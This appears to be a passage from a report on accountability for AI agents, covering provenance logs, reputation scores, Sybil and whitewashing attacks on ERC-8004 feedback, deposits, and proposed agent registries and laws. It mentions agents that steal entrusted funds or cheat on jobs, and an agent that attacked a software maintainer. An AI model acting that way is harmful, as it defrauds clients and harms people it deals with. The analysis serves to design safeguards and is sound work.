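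OpenAI gave a different account. It said it had started work on 1 September, after its researchers heard rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved, and had used about 10,000 agents, at a cost of millions of dollars. It denied looking at either mathematician's data while pursuing the proof. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that now OpenAI could see the other work, the two approaches appeared to be different. But the company conceded that "de-identified data" from the two mathematicians' use of its products might have helped improve its models, though it called this unlikely.

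A good provenance log could have settled some of this.

A complete log of every access to user data would show whether anyone at OpenAI opened Buckmaster's files. OpenAI would hold the log, and its signature would prove only that the company stood by its own account, so outsiders would need an independent auditor to check the log.

**Did a person point the agents towards Buckmaster's method?** A log would help most with this question. OpenAI could show an auditor the instructions it gave the agents on 1 September and the first message in which an agent took up the method. If the agent did so after failing with several other methods, that would count in OpenAI's favour. The log would also show if a researcher had suggested the method at the start, but not whether the researcher had thought of it independently or heard about it in conversation.

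**Did Buckmaster's use of Codex help to train the model?** Live Science reported in September that, according to OpenAI, his prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced it. That is consistent with the company's concession, since older data might have reached the model. A record of the source of all training data could show whether his material was included, but de-identifying the data to protect his privacy removes the link to him that he would need as evidence. Even if his material was included, someone would have to retrain the model without it to find out whether it had made a difference.

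Buckmaster and Alpöge could have timestamped a hash of each draft without revealing its contents. Publishing the drafts later would then have proved when they wrote them. This would establish who had the idea first, but not whether anyone copied it, because two groups can find the same method independently.

**Who should have been an author?** A record of contributions could show what Alpöge did. His employer would be irrelevant to authorship under ICMJE's conditions, which mathematicians do not have to follow. But if Buckmaster's allegation is right, the dispute was about rivalry between companies, and better records of the mathematics would not have prevented it.

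Altman acknowledged that OpenAI began work after hearing a rumour that Anthropic's models had solved a major problem. Knowing that a problem can be solved is valuable because it justifies spending millions of dollars on an attempt. But mathematicians have no convention for citing a rumour, and no log could show how much credit OpenAI owes for this one.

Alpöge and Buckmaster posted their own solution in November (Pagel, 2026, *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*). They now have public credit for a proof, but that does not establish what OpenAI knew in September. OpenAI holds most of the records that could, including the agents' instructions, the access logs and the training data. Silva would be in the same position if she had a dispute with the company that ran her agent, unless her contract gave her a copy of the logs during the work.

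## Can a reputation score keep an AI agent honest?

Clients can rarely see an agent's logs before they hire it. They can use signatures and credentials to check who runs the agent, but not to predict how it will handle their money. Several groups are therefore building reputation scores for agents from customer feedback, much as eBay does for sellers.

Clients can use a score to learn about an agent's past work. A score can also give the operator a reason to keep the agent honest, because a bad record drives away business. It stops being a deterrent if the operator can drop the agent's name and start again under a new one (whitewashing). It fails for both purposes if the operator can write the feedback under invented names (a Sybil attack). Researchers had worked out the theory of both problems by 2002, when the concern was people using extra email addresses.

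### Newcomers pay for other people's cheating

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) studied online communities where people can freely change their names. They mention a woman who faked an eating disorder to win sympathy in a chat group. The members found out and expelled her. She then joined a group for survivors of sexual abuse, and after that group expelled her too, she joined another.

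In their model, players meet in random pairs each round. Each player can see the record attached to the other's current name and decides whether to cooperate or cheat.

| Your payoff | The other player cooperates | The other player cheats |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 1 | −1 |
| You cheat | 2 | 0 |

If names are permanent, everybody can cooperate, because players can punish anyone who cheated in the previous round. If new names are free, a cheat can earn 2, then take a new name and play with people who trust newcomers. The players could make cheating pointless by threatening to stop cooperating after a single act of cheating, but then one malicious member, or one honest player who pressed the wrong key, would end cooperation for everyone.

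One arrangement that survives such mistakes is to make newcomers accept some cheating by veterans, as a form of dues. Suppose a tenth of the players leave after each round and new ones replace them, and veterans cheat newcomers in a share q of their meetings. In that share of meetings, a newcomer does 2 worse than a veteran would against a veteran, and 1 worse against another newcomer, whom a veteran would have cheated. Nine in ten players are veterans, so a newcomer's expected loss is q × (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1), or 1.9q. A veteran who cheats gains 1 immediately and has a 90 per cent chance of still being there in the next round to suffer this loss. Cheating therefore stops being worthwhile once 0.9 × 1.9q reaches 1, when q is about 58 per cent.

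With these dues, the average payoff per round is 1 − α/(2 − α), where α is the share of players who leave each round. The community loses about 5 per cent of the payoff from full cooperation at α = 0.1, and 14 per cent at α = 0.25. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other equilibrium gives a noticeably higher average payoff in a large community where people sometimes make mistakes, as long as α is below 0.3. Veterans have to be better off than newcomers, or cheats would start again under new names. Taking from newcomers and giving to veterans creates this gap with the least loss to the community.

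In practice, newcomers face various disadvantages, or dues, until they build a record. New sellers on eBay may have to accept lower prices, and in online card trading the person without a record has to post their card first. arXiv's endorsement rule also burdens newcomers because of how earlier users behaved. Many agents last for only one task, so if each had its own score, it could spend much of its working life under such disadvantages. A score that belonged to the operator would last longer.

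An entry fee for each new name would also discourage cheats, but Friedman and Resnick point out that a fee high enough to deter a rich cheat keeps out honest people with little money. They prefer a pseudonym that each person can get only once per community. An intermediary checks who is asking and certifies the pseudonym without seeing it. For agents, the intermediary would have to apply this limit to each person or company rather than each agent, since an operator can make as many agents as it likes.

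### One party, many names

That intermediary is hard to avoid. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* considers a network of computers that know each other only through messages. Without a trusted authority, a computer can either test newcomers itself or rely on others to vouch for them.

A test to show that two identities belong to different parties must require something that one party could not do for both, such as solving two hard puzzles at once. But an attacker whose machine is 100 times as powerful as the weakest honest party's can pass as 100 parties. If the tests happen at different times, the attacker can pass as any number of parties, because it can reuse its machine for each test.

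Vouching makes this worse. If the network accepts anyone whom five existing members vouch for, an attacker with five identities can use them to add any number of others. Douceur concluded that without a central authority, a large network can't prevent such attacks under realistic conditions.

The authority may be less obvious than a passport office. Douceur's examples include keys built into hardware, which depend on the company behind the hardware. Drake's proposal to tie agents' identities to security chips depends on such a company too. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* covered 90 papers that mention the attack, and about half either recommended certification or offered no solution.

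### What is a good record worth?

A score can deter cheating only if the cheater would lose more from losing the score than it would gain from cheating. Friedman and Resnick cite two studies from 2000 which suggest that negative comments lowered sellers' prices for at least some kinds of goods. Neither study showed a clear effect of positive comments.

If that pattern held generally, whitewashing would be very attractive to a seller with a few bad comments, who would gain from a new name and lose little by giving up the good comments. But both studies date from the early years of online auctions, and a third researcher found that eBay users went out of their way to collect positive comments, so they evidently expected some benefit.

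*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) scores a reputation from 0 to 1 on both its level, meaning how good the ratings are, and its maturity, meaning how much evidence supports them. In the paper's simulations, the amount of business an agent attracts is the square root of level times maturity. An agent with a level of 0.9 attracts 0.3 units of business if its maturity is 0.1, and three times as much if its maturity is 0.9.

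In each period, the agent has two options:

- It can continue honestly. It earns its fees, pays for good work and keeps its record for the next period.
- It can take the money that clients have entrusted to it. It then forfeits any deposit, pays the cost of starting again and has to rebuild its record from almost nothing.

An agent gains at least as much by staying honest as by stealing if the amount it could steal is no more than the profit it would lose while rebuilding its reputation, plus the cost of restarting, plus the deposit.

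Suppose an agent makes a profit of 100 a month. If it steals and restarts under a new name, its profit falls to zero and recovers at a constant rate over six months. It loses 300, half its normal profit for that period, and restarting costs another 10. If we don't discount future profits, its reputation deters only thefts below 310. If it holds 1,000 of its clients' money, it needs a deposit of at least 690.

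The deposit has to be larger if the agent can recover faster. An operator who could buy enough fake reviews to recover in one month would lose only 50 in profit and 10 in restart costs, so the deposit would have to be 940. Sybil attacks make whitewashing cheaper in this way. The deposit also has to be larger if clients fail to notice some thefts. If they noticed only half, the operator would have a 50% chance of losing 310 and the deposit, so the deposit would have to be 1,690, which is more than the agent could steal.

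### When a better reputation makes theft more tempting

Agents with excellent records can steal the most, so they are not necessarily the safest, even though they also have the most to lose. If the agent in the example doubles its business, it earns 200 a month and holds 2,000. Its reputation then deters thefts of up to 610, but the gap that a deposit has to cover grows from 690 to 1,390.

Gatta and colleagues work out when a better reputation makes theft more tempting, in the simplest case, where records change very slowly and there is no deposit. Let θ be the share of its business that an agent could steal, f the share it earns as a fee, and β the weight it gives to next period's profit compared with this period's. Temptation grows with reputation if θ is greater than f/(1 − β), the total value of all future fees on the same amount of business. In their main example, θ is 70 per cent and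 f is 6 per cent. An agent with a β of 0.9 values its future fees at 60 per cent of one period's business, so a better reputation makes theft more tempting. If β is 0.95, the fees are worth 120 per cent, and a better reputation makes the agent more honest.

A short-lived agent would have a low β, which is a further reason to attach scores to operators that expect to stay in business.

In the simulations, theft was generally worthwhile in fewer situations when misconduct forced the agent to start a new record than when it could keep its name with a lower rating. An agent that keeps its name also keeps the maturity of its record, so it recovers sooner. A marketplace that only lowers a thief's rating may therefore be too lenient.

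All of this assumes that whoever controls the agent wants long-term profit. The anonymous operator of MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked a software maintainer, called it a social experiment and had no profits to lose. Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, observes that nobody can shame an agent into compliance or meaningfully fine it. The model describes the operator's incentives, which cannot prevent an honest mistake or stop an agent from cheating against its operator's wishes.

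### Deposits also burden honest agents

Even an agent that would never steal has to put up the deposit of 690. If that money could have earned 1 per cent a month elsewhere, the agent gives up 6.90 of its monthly profit of 100. With a lower profit, an agent has less to lose by stealing, so the deposit has to rise to about 711 to have the same effect.

Deposits can also affect the quality of the work. Gatta and colleagues prove that, for agents that stay honest, a larger deposit never increases effort and may reduce it. Agents invest in quality to attract more business later, and a deposit makes that business less profitable. The researchers therefore recommend the smallest deposit that prevents theft. Paying interest on the deposit would also help.

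Somebody has to decide when an agent forfeits its deposit, which Friedman and Resnick gave as a disadvantage of deposits. The decision isn't always easy. When helper 17 got Maria Silva's patients' heights wrong, the company's agent did bad work but stole nothing. Taking its deposit for that might lead honest operators to avoid difficult jobs, but returning the deposit could let a dishonest operator pass off fraud as a mistake.

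Xu suggests that agents without money use their reputation as collateral. An agent would borrow against a score that combines its past results, and would lose some of that score if it failed to repay. This avoids tying up money, but the reputation in the example is worth only 310 to its owner, so an agent that borrowed 1,000 against it would have a good reason to disappear without repaying.

### ERC-8004

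The largest test of public scores for agents so far is ERC-8004, a standard for registering agents on Ethereum and compatible blockchains, which are shared public databases. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, published the first draft in August 2025, and the system went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. It has three parts:

- The Identity Registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file that describes its services. The number takes the form of a token, which the owner can sell.
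- The Reputation Registry holds feedback. Each entry consists of a number and up to two labels for what it measures, such as speed or reliability.
- The Validation Registry is for independent checks. A validator might, for example, repeat the agent's work and put up a deposit as a guarantee of its own honesty.

An early version of Ethereum's *ERC-8004* specification limited scores to between 0 and 100 and let clients leave feedback only if the agent had authorised it beforehand. An agent could have used this rule to avoid reviews from unhappy customers. The contracts now in use let anybody except the agent's owner or operator leave feedback, and place almost no limit on the scores. The designers admitted that "Sybil attacks are still possible" even under the stricter version. They expected other services to work out which reviewers deserved trust.

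Owners can sell their tokens, along with the feedback attached to them. Friedman and Resnick, discussing earlier research, mention one advantage of this: an owner who plans to leave the market has a reason to behave well until the end if they can sell a clean name. But the buyer may be much less competent or honest than the person who earned the record.

### A better score for a fraction of a cent

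For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and piece of feedback on the three busiest blockchains up to 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Feedback with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
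| Reviewers who appear to be coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removing those reviewers' | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of one feedback record | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Only about 12,000 of the 173,473 registered agents, or 7 per cent, had a valid file that listed a service. Owners had registered many of the rest in bulk. On Ethereum, 446 transactions accounted for almost half of all agents. Registrations have continued to rise, and *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) puts the total across blockchain-based markets at more than 550,000 by October. As with ORCID, the number of registrations is a poor measure of how many people use the system.

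The figures for coordinated reviewers are less certain. Xiong and colleagues grouped reviewers whose accounts first received money from the same source, which could also catch unrelated people who got their first coins from the same exchange. But the largest groups also behaved suspiciously, working through long lists of agents and giving them the same few scores and labels. On BNB Smart Chain, 76 reviewers had written all 29,444 records, an average of 387 each.

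On Base, only 6.2 per cent of reviewers had ever made the type of payment that agents normally accept, a finding that does not depend on who funded whom. The other reviewers may have paid in some other way or used a free service, but nobody reading their feedback could tell whether they had.

Scores are also easy to change, because the standard's built-in summary is a simple average. If an agent has ten ratings averaging 80, its operator could raise the average to 90 with ten more ratings of 100, which would cost under three cents in total on Base. A single rating of 190 would do the same, since the contract does not reject numbers above 100. Xiong's group calculated that one rating of about −155,000 would lower the most-reviewed agent's average from 99.9 to zero, even though it had 1,552 ratings.

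Little money is at stake so far. Among agents on Base whose payments the researchers could trace, the median had received $0.70 in total. That is still 259 times the cost of the feedback needed to raise a typical agent's score past 90. The researchers did not examine whether anyone had lost money by trusting a false score.

Several of the group's recommendations would make manipulation harder, but each has a weakness. A few extreme ratings cannot move a median far, as they can an average. But a median stops working when most ratings are false, and on Base the suspicious reviewers had written 92.6 per cent of the ratings. Requiring proof of payment would exclude most of the current feedback, though an operator could still pay its own agent from another account, leave a good review and keep the money, less a small fee. Counting all accounts with the same source of funds as one reviewer would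 catch today's campaigns, but operators could start using more sources.

The Validation Registry is the part of ERC-8004 that depends least on what customers say, but by May nobody had put it into use on these blockchains. The standard does not cover penalties for dishonest validators.

### Citation rings

Researchers' records have the same weakness. Universities and funders often look at citation counts, which gives people a reason to inflate them. The invented authors in the paper mill that Springer Nature exposed, for example, cited one another in most of their articles.

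A citation ring needs few papers to raise its members' scores. One common score, the h-index, is the largest number h for which a researcher has h papers with at least h citations each. Suppose ten invented authors write ten papers each, and every paper cites ten papers by the other nine authors. The 100 papers then contain 1,000 citations. If the ring spreads them evenly, every paper gets ten and every author has an h-index of 10. Removing self-citations would make no difference, because no author cites their own papers.

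Editors used to limit citation rings, because a journal had to accept each paper. Ratings on ERC-8004 don't need anyone's acceptance, and papers may no longer need it either. The AI author Rachel So received a citation without publishing in any journal. An index that counts papers published outside journals would let one operator build a whole ring.

Reputation nevertheless works fairly well for a researcher like Silva. In the economic model's terms, her record is very mature, and if she started over she would lose the reputation she has built over her career. A paper mill can invent an author with some work and drop the name after the first complaint. An agent could be in either position, depending on whether its record can be traced to an owner who cannot easily disappear. A credential tied to a registered company would help make that link.

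### Limiting losses instead of ranking agents

AgentValve limits how much money honest agents can lose to dishonest ones, instead of calculating a score for each agent.

Each agent states how much it is willing to risk on particular others. Suppose honest agents trust a fraudster through two links, each worth $10. Any payment from an honest agent to the fraudster, or to one of its invented identities, has to pass through one of these links and use up some of its capacity. Even if the fraudster creates 10,000 identities that trust each other without limit, honest agents can have no more than $20 at risk. A good or neutral review frees the capacity a payment used for later payments, and a bad review removes that capacity permanently.

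A malicious customer could abuse this rule by leaving bad reviews to destroy trust between honest agents. AgentValve therefore requires customers to gain capacity first, by paying honest agents and leaving good reviews. It also limits the number of links in a route. If the limit is five, each dollar the attacker has paid honest agents can destroy at most four dollars of trust between them.

Zhang and colleagues tested a prototype with up to 10,000 invented identities, and losses stayed within the limit. It cost between $0.04 and $0.21 to approve a typical payment, which is reasonable for a large purchase but a lot for agents that earn less than a dollar.

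The system also needs a set of agents that everyone accepts as honest from the start, and new sellers pay one of them for their first link. It therefore has both a central authority and dues for newcomers, as the results of Douceur and of Friedman and Resnick would suggest. The system's advantage is that a mistake about whom to trust costs a known amount.

### Does a score survive a change of model?

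Even genuine feedback can mislead if the agent has changed since customers wrote it. ERC-8004 attaches feedback to the agent's number, and the owner can replace the model behind that number while keeping the feedback.

Suppose an agent does 1,000 jobs with one model and cheats in 80 of them. Its operator then switches to a model that cheats in 63 of the next 100. Even if customers notice and report every case, the share of honest jobs on the agent's record falls only from 92 to 87 per cent. A new customer would see a respectable score for an agent that now cheats in most of its jobs.

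Counting only the last 100 jobs would make the score reflect a new model sooner, bringing it down to 37 per cent, but it would also let a thief erase a bad record with 100 honest jobs.

Another option is to start a new score for each version of the agent. Honest operators would then face a newcomer's disadvantages after every update, which might discourage them from installing a safer model. Dishonest operators could escape a bad score by releasing a new version under the same name.

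Separate records for the operator and the version would be better. The operator decides whether to steal, refund a failed job or report a change of model, so evidence about these decisions should stay on the operator's record through every update. Evidence about how well the agent converts units or how often it cheats on tests belongs on the version's record. Xu would also divide scores by type of task, because an agent that reviews code well may be poor at creative writing.

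Separate records would also help newcomers. Unlike a person who joins a marketplace, a new agent may use a model that others have already tested thousands of times, and a customer could examine that earlier work. The customer would have to trust the operator to name the right model, and the operator's own record could help her decide whether to. If the company that worked for Silva switched models again, she could see that it had corrected its past mistakes for free, and that the new version had completed only 40 jobs.

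## Who would have to adopt agent identifiers, and who should run them?

A reputation that follows the operator is useful only if operators register, and those with the worst records have the least reason to. Many researchers got an ORCID iD because a journal required one. No comparable institution yet requires identifiers for agents, and there is no agreement on who should run or pay for the registry.

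### What each party would pay and gain

| Party | Costs | Gains |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Keeping version records; complaints about agents that other people built | Finding the agents that use a faulty version |
| Commercial operator | Registration, new certificates and logs; a bad record it can't drop | Access to services that insist on identification |
| Person running an agent at home | Setting up keys, and perhaps disclosing a name | Almost nothing until a service insists |
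| Website | Software to check signatures; sales lost by turning agents away | Blocking one operator without blocking everyone |
| Journal | Changes to submission software that another company controls | Finding every paper that a faulty agent worked on |
| Payment network | New rules and software for banks and shops | Fewer disputed purchases; fees from a new kind of sale |

As with ORCID, the people who would do the work of adopting agent identifiers are often not the ones who would benefit. A shop could require agents to have identifiers, but it might lose money if it did so before other shops.

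Suppose a shop gets 1,000 visits a day from agents. An honest visit earns it $2, and each of the 50 abusive visits costs it $10. Registered agents make 30 per cent of the visits, none of them abusive. If the shop turned away every unregistered agent, it would save $500 but lose 650 honest visits worth $1,300. If registered agents made 90 per cent of the visits, it would still save $500 but lose only $100. The shop would gain from the rule only if registered agents made more than 70 per cent of the visits.

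Operators, meanwhile, have little reason to register until shops require it. A very large shop could break this deadlock, because operators would register rather than lose access to it. A group of shops could do the same by acting together, as publishers did when they committed to requiring ORCID iDs. But the publishers had an easier task, since authors needed the journals and could register in minutes.

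### Agents that nobody has a reason to register

Many agents would probably stay outside any voluntary identity system, according to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026). A company can issue identifiers to the agents it runs, but it has "no incentive to issue identities to agents it does not control", and people who run agents on their own machines have no comparable issuer. Nobody can compel these people to join, so controls based on identity reach only the agents whose operators chose to take part.

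This is convincing for a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, which would take on cost and complaints by vouching for a stranger's agent. It is less convincing for a company that sells identifiers, such as GoDaddy, which gains a customer whenever somebody else's agent needs a domain name. A person with a domain can register an agent with ANS. The bigger obstacle for these people is that they have no reason to register.

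Reid and colleagues' own comparison supports this. They point to Let's Encrypt, which issues free, automated certificates to websites and helped make encrypted connections nearly universal. They found no equivalent for agents, and nobody with the authority or funding to create one. But website owners were also under pressure to adopt encryption, because browsers began to label unencrypted pages "not secure". Let's Encrypt had an easier task too, because a computer can check in seconds that somebody controls a domain, whereas linking an agent to a real person requires checking that person's identity.

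Registering owners instead of agents would at least reduce the number of checks. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had over 1.5 million agents, but Reid and colleagues report that security researchers found only about 17,000 people behind them. That is roughly 88 agents per person, although the researchers may have missed some.

Filling in a registration form is unlikely to deter agents as it deterred researchers. In the AI Village, an experiment in which agents share an online environment, the organisers asked the agents to interact with others outside it. The agents registered themselves in public directories such as a2aregistry.org. But registration this easy can fill a registry with entries that nobody checks or uses, as happened with ERC-8004 on public blockchains.

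### Where could a requirement bind?

Journals could require ORCID iDs because authors had to pass through their submission systems. Agents also pass through a few places that somebody controls.

| Place | In force or announced by 2026 | Can an agent use a human's account? | Risk of empty registrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card payments | Optional agent services from Mastercard, Visa and Stripe | Yes, with the customer's card number | Low, because a bank knows the cardholder |
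| Large websites | Signed requests; two US bills | Yes, by controlling the customer's browser | High if operators vouch for themselves |
| Code hosting | GitHub's terms make a human responsible for each automated account | Yes | High if an email address is enough |
| Manuscript systems | ORCID sign-in and AI disclosure, both for human authors | Yes, and editors would rarely notice | High if editors never use the record |

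Mastercard's Agent Pay launched in Australia in January 2026 for people with Commonwealth Bank debit cards or Westpac credit cards. According to Reid and colleagues, the shop, its bank and the cardholder's bank can tell that an agent made the purchase. Visa and Stripe launched similar services over the same period. Customers can still bypass these services by giving an agent their card number.

Card networks have unusual power to change behaviour because their rules determine who pays for fraud. Andrew Shikiar, head of the FIDO Alliance, writes in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that the United States kept magnetic-stripe cards until annual fraud losses had passed $16 billion. In October 2015 the networks began charging certain counterfeit-card losses to the shop or the bank, whichever had not adopted chips.

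A similar rule could make shops pay for fraud by agents they had failed to identify. However, although a shop can tell whether a card has a chip, it can't tell whether a person or an agent typed the number. The rule would be fair only if shops could detect hidden agents, and a shop that could detect them might block them.

Websites can refuse unsigned requests from programs, but an agent that controls a customer's own browser looks much like the customer. Rewarding identification may work better. If sites gave registered agents a faster and more reliable connection than clicking through web pages, honest operators would have a reason to register their agents, though dishonest ones would still pass theirs off as people.

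GitHub's terms of service have long required a human to set up each automated account, provide a valid email address and take responsibility for what the account does. This rule did not help Scott Shambaugh find the owner of the agent MJ Rathbun. To identify agents' owners reliably, GitHub would have to verify every user, including volunteers who have never used an agent, because an operator can pass an agent off as a person.

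A journal could ask for the agent's identifier in its manuscript submission system. Authors who already hide their use of AI would leave the field blank, and others might create an identifier just to fill it in. The field would be worth having only if editors used it. A stricter rule makes sense for preprint servers such as aiXiv, which accept papers directly from agents.

Using a human's account does less harm in some of these places than in others. If Maria Silva lets an agent submit her paper through her own account, the journal doesn't know about the agent, but a cardiologist still answers for the work. If somebody opens a GitHub account for an agent under a false name, there may be nobody to hold responsible. So it is more important to verify who owns an account than to detect every agent that uses one.

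### Laws and bills

Some laws already require people to disclose that a machine is involved. Since July 2019, California has banned the use of bots that deceive people about being artificial in order to sell something or influence a vote. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires developers to design systems that interact with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. Neither rule requires anyone to give an agent an identifier or name its owner.

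A US bill goes further. Senator Mark Warner published a discussion draft in June 2026 and introduced the bill on 21 July. The draft, *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Warner, 2026), would require agent providers to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, before they could use large platforms' interfaces for agents. A large platform is one with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers in a month, so hardly any journal would qualify.

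The draft sets out how registration would work:

1. A provider registers with the FTC, which may let it vouch for its own compliance.
2. The FTC, or an independent certifier that it recognises, evaluates the registration within 180 days.
3. The provider's agents may then use the platforms' interfaces on behalf of customers, on fair and non-discriminatory terms. They must keep records of their actions, and may not pass on a customer's authority without specific permission.
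4. A platform may refuse agents whose provider has not registered, and the FTC may remove a provider that breaks the rules.

The provider would have to register, not each agent, so a company running a million copies would register once. People who run an agent only for themselves would also have to register. Warner thus tries to include the home users whom Reid and colleagues expect not to take part.

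But these users could avoid registering by not using the special interface. The law firm DWT (2026) points out that the bill does not address an agent that controls a user's browser and acts "as" the user. The bill also leaves open who pays when an identified agent exceeds its authority, for instance by booking a far more expensive hotel than its user expected. DWT described the bill as pending in the Senate's commerce committee.

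The Office of Sen. Warner (2026) called the proposed list an "FTC registry for trusted AI agents", but "trusted" is too strong a word if providers can certify themselves. Self-certification could lead to neglected entries, as ORCID mandates did. A provider would risk more than a researcher does, though, because the draft would make the FTC count each affected user as a separate violation when it sets a fine.

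A second federal bill from July, the Stealth Bot Prohibition Act, covers crawlers, the programs that collect pages from websites. It would require AI-powered crawlers that conceal themselves to disclose their identity and purpose, according to MediaPost's *Bipartisan Bill Targets AI Stealth Bots* (2026).

Estonia plans to let people register their agents but not require it. *Estonia's Code for AI* (Teige, 2026) reports that the cabinet approved a bill on 12 November 2026 that would amend the Public Information Act to let people register an "agent code". The code would link an agent to a person in a state register. When Estonia announced the idea in June, *Estonia to give AI agents their own ID numbers* (Stan, 2026) explained that users would benefit by not having to hand an agent their entire digital identity.

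Estonia's plan extends its existing system of digital identity and delegated authority to software that acts for people, and does not make agents legal persons. *Built for Delegation* (Ilves, 2026) makes this correction because some news reports suggested that the agents would get legal rights.

The government first intended to let people and companies register several agents each. Now it will let only individuals register, with one agent each, while it assesses how the system works. This would not suit the company that worked for Silva, whose agent started forty helpers in a day. But it would make Sybil attacks much harder, because the operator of a website that accepted these codes would know that a hundred of them belonged to a hundred people.

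Cybernetica, a company that helped to design Estonia's digital government, wrote 11 pages of objections to the country's plan to register AI agents. Its main argument, according to Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia's AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026), is that registration does not make an agent secure unless the agent can also authenticate itself and sign documents as reliably as a person with an Estonian ID card. This objection is serious because anyone who learned an agent's code could present it as their own. If users gave broad authority to agents with weaker security, the whole system would become less secure.

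No ministry had approved the draft by the October deadline. Critics called the plan a publicity stunt and supporters called it bold, according to *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику* (2026), an article in the Estonian business newspaper Деловые ведомости.

In June 2026, China announced its first national standard for connecting AI agents, which gives them "digital ID cards". *AI agents get 'digital ID cards' under China's first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026) describes the aim as cutting costs and improving security so that more businesses adopt agents. The standard covers everything from registering agents and issuing their credentials to calling outside services (Darth Sahara, 2026, *Китай создал национальный стандарт для ИИ-агентов с идентификацией и контролем доступа*). Some Chinese national standards are mandatory and others are only recommended,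 so a standard does not in itself create a duty to register.

In November, 20 organisations including Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent signed a voluntary agreement on agents, led by a research institute under China's industry ministry. They promised to build systems for verifying agents and to make different companies' agents compatible (ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026)). If these companies required identifiers on their own platforms, many operators would have to adopt them even without a law.

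### How ORCID is governed

ORCID shows what a neutral registry needs. Its member organisations elect the board, and two seats are reserved for researchers not affiliated with a member organisation. Members' fees cover its costs, and researchers register for free. ORCID can't start charging researchers or sell the registry unless a majority of its members agree.

In October 2024, ORCID (2024) published an assessment of itself against the Principles of Open Scholarly Infrastructure, a set of 15 principles for organisations that run shared research services. It rated itself as follows:

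- Highly compliant with 11, including open data, transparent governance and charging for services instead of data.
- Partly compliant with two. Its software is open source, but rebuilding the whole system from the published code would be very difficult. It also has no detailed plan for handing over to a successor.
- Minimally compliant with two: a promise not to enforce patents, and incentives to finish its mission and close. ORCID objects that an organisation providing permanent identifiers should not plan to close.

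ORCID declined to adopt the principles formally because it did not want to promise something it couldn't fully support. Nobody outside ORCID audited its ratings of itself, but its reasons for marking itself down are specific enough for others to check.

ORCID took nine years to cover its costs, and relied until 2019 on loans from early members and grants from charities. It still spends about a quarter of its resources on recruiting and supporting members. An agent registry that copied this model now and grew at the same pace would break even in 2035. A World Economic Forum article cites estimates that agents could handle $3 trillion to $5 trillion of purchases a year by 2030, so companies are unlikely to wait that long.

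Free registration may not carry over to agents either, because owners could easily escape a bad reputation by registering a new name. An agent registry would need to charge for each name or verify the owner.

An agent registry would be easier to rescue than ORCID if it failed. ORCID publishes its public data every year for anyone to reuse, but a successor would not have the private email addresses and passwords that people use to sign in. An agent signs in with a private key that it already holds, so a successor to its registry could copy the list of public keys and keep recognising the agents, if websites agreed to trust the successor.

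### Who wants to run the agent registries?

Most of the organisations promoting agent identity would benefit if others adopted their approach. For example, Sine (2026), an executive at the domain registrar GoDaddy, argues in *AI agents still have a trust problem* for a shared system based on domain names, and warns that companies' own systems would divide the market into "private silos".

The argument is reasonable, since many competing companies sell domains and no single company controls them all. But Sine also claims, as the Linux Foundation does, that ANS can show whether an agent's software has changed. The specification does not provide for this. In one of Sine's examples, a supplier buys a purchasing agent, keeps its domain and software, and nudges it to recommend the supplier's own products. A check on the domain would still succeed after the sale, so somebody would have to report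 or discover the new owner.

Identity companies have a similar interest. *Agents are going rogue* (McConvey, 2026) lists GLEIF, the FIDO Alliance and iProov, which sells face-recognition checks, among those working on trust and human approval for agents. Google and Mastercard have proposed their own methods for showing that a customer authorised a payment. Blockchain registries such as ERC-8004 charge each user a transaction fee, so they don't need member organisations to fund them, but nobody checks the owners.

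None of this makes the proposals wrong. Publishers also benefited from ORCID and helped to pay for it. But universities, funders and researchers have a say in how ORCID is run, while a small shop or a person with an agent at home has little influence over a payment company's rules.

### One registry, several or none?

With a single non-profit registry, a shop would need to check only one list, and an operator expelled for fraud could not move to another registry. Reid and colleagues suggest that a government-funded standards body might be best placed to bring people together to build shared identity infrastructure.

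ORCID's experience is less encouraging for an agent registry than it seems, because ORCID makes very few judgements about people. It lets anyone in the research community register and does not decide who counts as a researcher. Shops would want an agent registry to expel dishonest operators. To do that, the registry would need investigators and an appeals process, and a wrong decision could put a company out of business. Countries might not accept a common registry either. US sanctions prevent ORCID from having voting members in some countries, and China is already developing its own system.

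Several registries could instead follow common technical rules. Companies could use their legal entity identifiers, website owners could use their domains, and Estonians could use their agent codes. Shikiar favours open standards that no company owns, and cites passkeys, which let people sign in to billions of accounts without a password. Each registry could also specialise in owners it knows how to check.

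But a dishonest operator would choose the registry with the weakest checks, and could register again elsewhere after being expelled. To prevent this, the registries would need common minimum checks on owners and a way to tell each other about expulsions, in addition to common data formats. Reid and colleagues warn that in decentralised systems there is no reliable way to tell everyone that a credential is no longer valid. Credentials that expire quickly help, but are awkward for agents that run for months.

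The third option is to have no registry of agents and rely on the people behind them. Banks already know who their cardholders are, and journals can ask authors to sign in. This option is the cheapest and would avoid some of the privacy problems of a central list. It fails when the owner is hidden, as in Shambaugh's case, or when someone needs to stop one faulty copy of an agent without closing its owner's account.

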